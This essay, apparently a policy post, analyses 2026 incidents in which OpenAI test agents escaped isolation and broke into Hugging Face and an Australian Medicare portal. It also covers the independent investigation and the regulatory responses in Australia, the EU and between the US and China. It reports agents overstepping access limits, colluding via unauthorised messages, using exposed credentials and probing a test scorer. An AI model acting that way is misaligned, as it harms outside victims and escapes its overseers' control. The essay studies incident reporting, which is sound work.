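From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

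Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and said that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. But OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to a talk OpenAI gave in August, reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

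Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to help with detection, because it owned the computers. It could also publish its own evidence, and in late July it released a technical account with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI had already said that its models had no malicious intent, but the claim was more convincing coming from Hugging Face, because it was the victim.

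OpenAI released information in stages. On 28 July it disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly. It spoke at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

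OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the breach, which they had no legal right to do without its consent, and they agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, mainly to fill gaps they had found in the data. METR took no fee but used free computing credits, which it valued at about $400,000.

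OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the earlier months when agents were using unauthorised message boards during training, and a later period when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

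METR had recently described the access a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. It got some of this:

| What METR said investigators need | What it got at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| To run every model involved | No access to the main one, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete records or test environments | About 1,300 agent transcripts, most with small gaps |
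| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Three people could not read all these transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out. Outside investigators of very large incidents will probably need AI to read the evidence, and using a model from a different developer would be safer.

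METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also discloses that its investigators worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

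A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory above some level of severity.

The investigation was still useful for prevention. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hiding the solutions would not have removed that motive.

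OpenAI largely decided the remedies. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stronger security for its research systems, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a centralised process for responding to incidents. METR did not see this report before publication. Hugging Face got a place in a programme that gives trusted security teams access to OpenAI's models for defence, which is useful but doesn't include a say in how OpenAI runs its next test.

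### The Medicare intrusion

The second victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The dates below are in Australian time; some accounts use another time zone and put the intrusion on 18 June.

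| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals-intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
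| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident and a rapid review |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic give their views to Parliament |
| 10 November | The government releases 18 recommendations and a plan for new laws |

OpenAI took 54 days to document the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it. The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. A legal deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay, but the government also needs to tell companies where to send reports and have someone ready to read them.

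The harm appears to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia could check this against its own logs only after OpenAI had told it to look.

The agency's security chief also wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A member of the minister's staff had just raised the possibility that the company would go public first. Victims have good reasons to keep a flaw quiet until they fix it, but a government that can veto publication can also hide its own slow response.

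### The rapid review and the parliamentary inquiry

Only government bodies carried out the rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* put the department in charge, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the signals-intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. As the victim, Services Australia had a part in the investigation, but it was also helping to judge a response in which it had been slow. The government has published the recommendations but not the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested national security was the reason.

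Parliament gave outsiders another way to be heard. A joint committee was already taking evidence on AI and sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that month that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. At present, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such intrusions. Parliament also helped make the emails and text messages public. The minister responsible for Services Australia released them on 23 November at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman.

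Australia had no obvious way to punish OpenAI. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent's actions broke no current law.

The 18 recommendations address several of these problems. They include considering compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause, and exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Another is for officials to consider criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The government accepted all 18, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that asking officials to consider a reporting rule creates no duty and sets no start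 date.

### Australia's plan for frontier AI companies

The laws that the government announced on the same day would go further. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
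- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government hasn't yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, so private evaluators may have no role under this duty. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked the government to set skill requirements for people who test models and investigate serious incidents.

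As announced, the duty to notify also requires companies to tell the government rather than the victim. If an agent broke into a private hospital, the hospital would depend on the government to pass the message on, and the Medicare case shows how long that can take. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring companies to notify both.

Deciding how far to protect companies that report incidents will be harder. The parliamentary committee wants to expand "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information against a company. A developer that fears prosecution may search its records less carefully, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by reviewing old activity. But very broad protection would let a company escape punishment for negligence by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report itself and leave investigators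 free to use evidence they find elsewhere.

### Reporting in the EU and between the United States and China

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded all of these deadlines.

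The duty probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare intrusion, even if it had happened in Europe. The agent probably did too little damage for the Act to count it as a serious incident. It also ran on an internal model rather than one on the EU market, as did most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. Australia's recommendations may be broader, because they cover misaligned behaviour and raise the possibility of protecting reports of near misses.

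The American government announced an incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. A channel between governments doesn't oblige any company to report incidents, so each government can pass on only what it has already learned.

| | EU AI Act | Australia's plan | US–China channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier AI companies | Governments |
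| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Australian government | The other government |
| Penalty for a silent company | Fines | "Significant penalties", not yet set | None under the channel itself |

The people at each end also need to understand a warning and have the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the channel existed, argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise and the authority. CAISI can test models but can't control their release, while American security agencies have more authority but less testing experience. China has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. An earlier dialogue, which began in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to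 the dialogue's reliance on generalist diplomats and security officials.

Even a channel that worked well would leave out every other country. Although Australia is an American ally, it learned about the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI's email. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found especially clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises.

### What the incidents changed

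Parts of the Australian plan predate the Medicare intrusion, so the intrusion does not explain all of it. The government had planned ten mandatory guardrails for AI but dropped them in 2025. Region (2026), an Australian news site, reports that the government also scrapped an advisory body of AI experts within months of announcing it, after spending almost $200,000 searching for members. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government's national AI plan of December 2025 left major AI incidents to existing crisis arrangements.

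The government had changed direction before OpenAI told it about the intrusion. In July 2026 Albanese announced an Office of AI and national AI standards, so the standards were not a response to the Medicare case. The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert* describes the speech, and Middleton's *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026) dates it to July. In September the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said the breach had confirmed the government's priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC.

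The intrusion clearly caused the rapid review, and probably the proposal for a failure-to-prevent offence. It also gave ministers a vivid argument for compulsory notification. Its effect on the regulator and the evaluations is harder to judge. In October, after the incident became public, the parliamentary committee recommended something similar to each of the six duties, but its members may have reached the same view without the incident.

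The US–China dialogue came out of a May summit, so it also predates both disclosures. The incident channel came later. The Hugging Face breach may have made the channel seem more urgent, but the order of events alone doesn't show that.

### Why victims get information before decisions

Hugging Face and Services Australia both took part in notification and investigation, and Hugging Face also took part in detection, but neither gained a vote on how OpenAI tests or releases models. The Australian government may soon have much stronger rights to information, but none of the six duties it announced would require its approval before a release.

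One reason developers give victims information rather than a veto is that a report concerns an event that has already happened, whereas a veto could delay every future product. Developers also don't need victims' votes, but they can use victims' logs to check their own account of an incident, so both sides learn more by sharing what they have.

Developers may prefer mandatory reporting. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits to an intrusion looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. A rule that applies to every developer removes this disadvantage, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome one. Dario Amodei has gone further and called for an agency that could block releases. Such an agency would need enough experts to judge each model, while a government can start receiving reports with far fewer.

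There is also a case for keeping investigation and decision-making apart. The NTSB can compel companies to provide evidence, but it can't write aviation rules, so it is free to criticise those rules as well as the airline. It makes recommendations, and the transport department must respond within 90 days. An AI investigator with similar powers would have far more influence than METR had at OpenAI, even without a vote on any release.

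A victim's leverage also fades quickly. Australian ministers had the most public attention in September, but they don't expect to pass their laws until 2027. If companies make concessions only under threat, they will have less reason to accept strict terms by then, unless another incident happens first.

### Secrecy and small groups

Attackers can also use a report of an unfixed flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Every extra person who knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely, so companies tell the few people who can fix it and those they already trust. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI privately told the vendor about the flaws its models had found and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of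 the attack. METR left the names of some affected services out of its report because nobody had publicly linked them to the incident.

A small group is the right choice while the flaw remains open, but the same people tend to be chosen each time. Those who handled the last incident discreetly are called about the next one, so newcomers have no chance to earn that trust. Secrecy can also last longer than necessary. Services Australia took its portal offline on 15 September, after which nobody could use the flaw against it, but the public learned of the intrusion nine days later. The government may have needed some of that time to check its other systems. That would be a weaker reason for keeping the whole review secret indefinitely.

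Security researchers have a partial solution. They often give a vendor a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Incident laws could similarly require an immediate private report to the victim and the regulator, then a public version by a set date unless the regulator gives a reason for delay. Only a small group would hear at first, but outsiders would know when to expect the public version.
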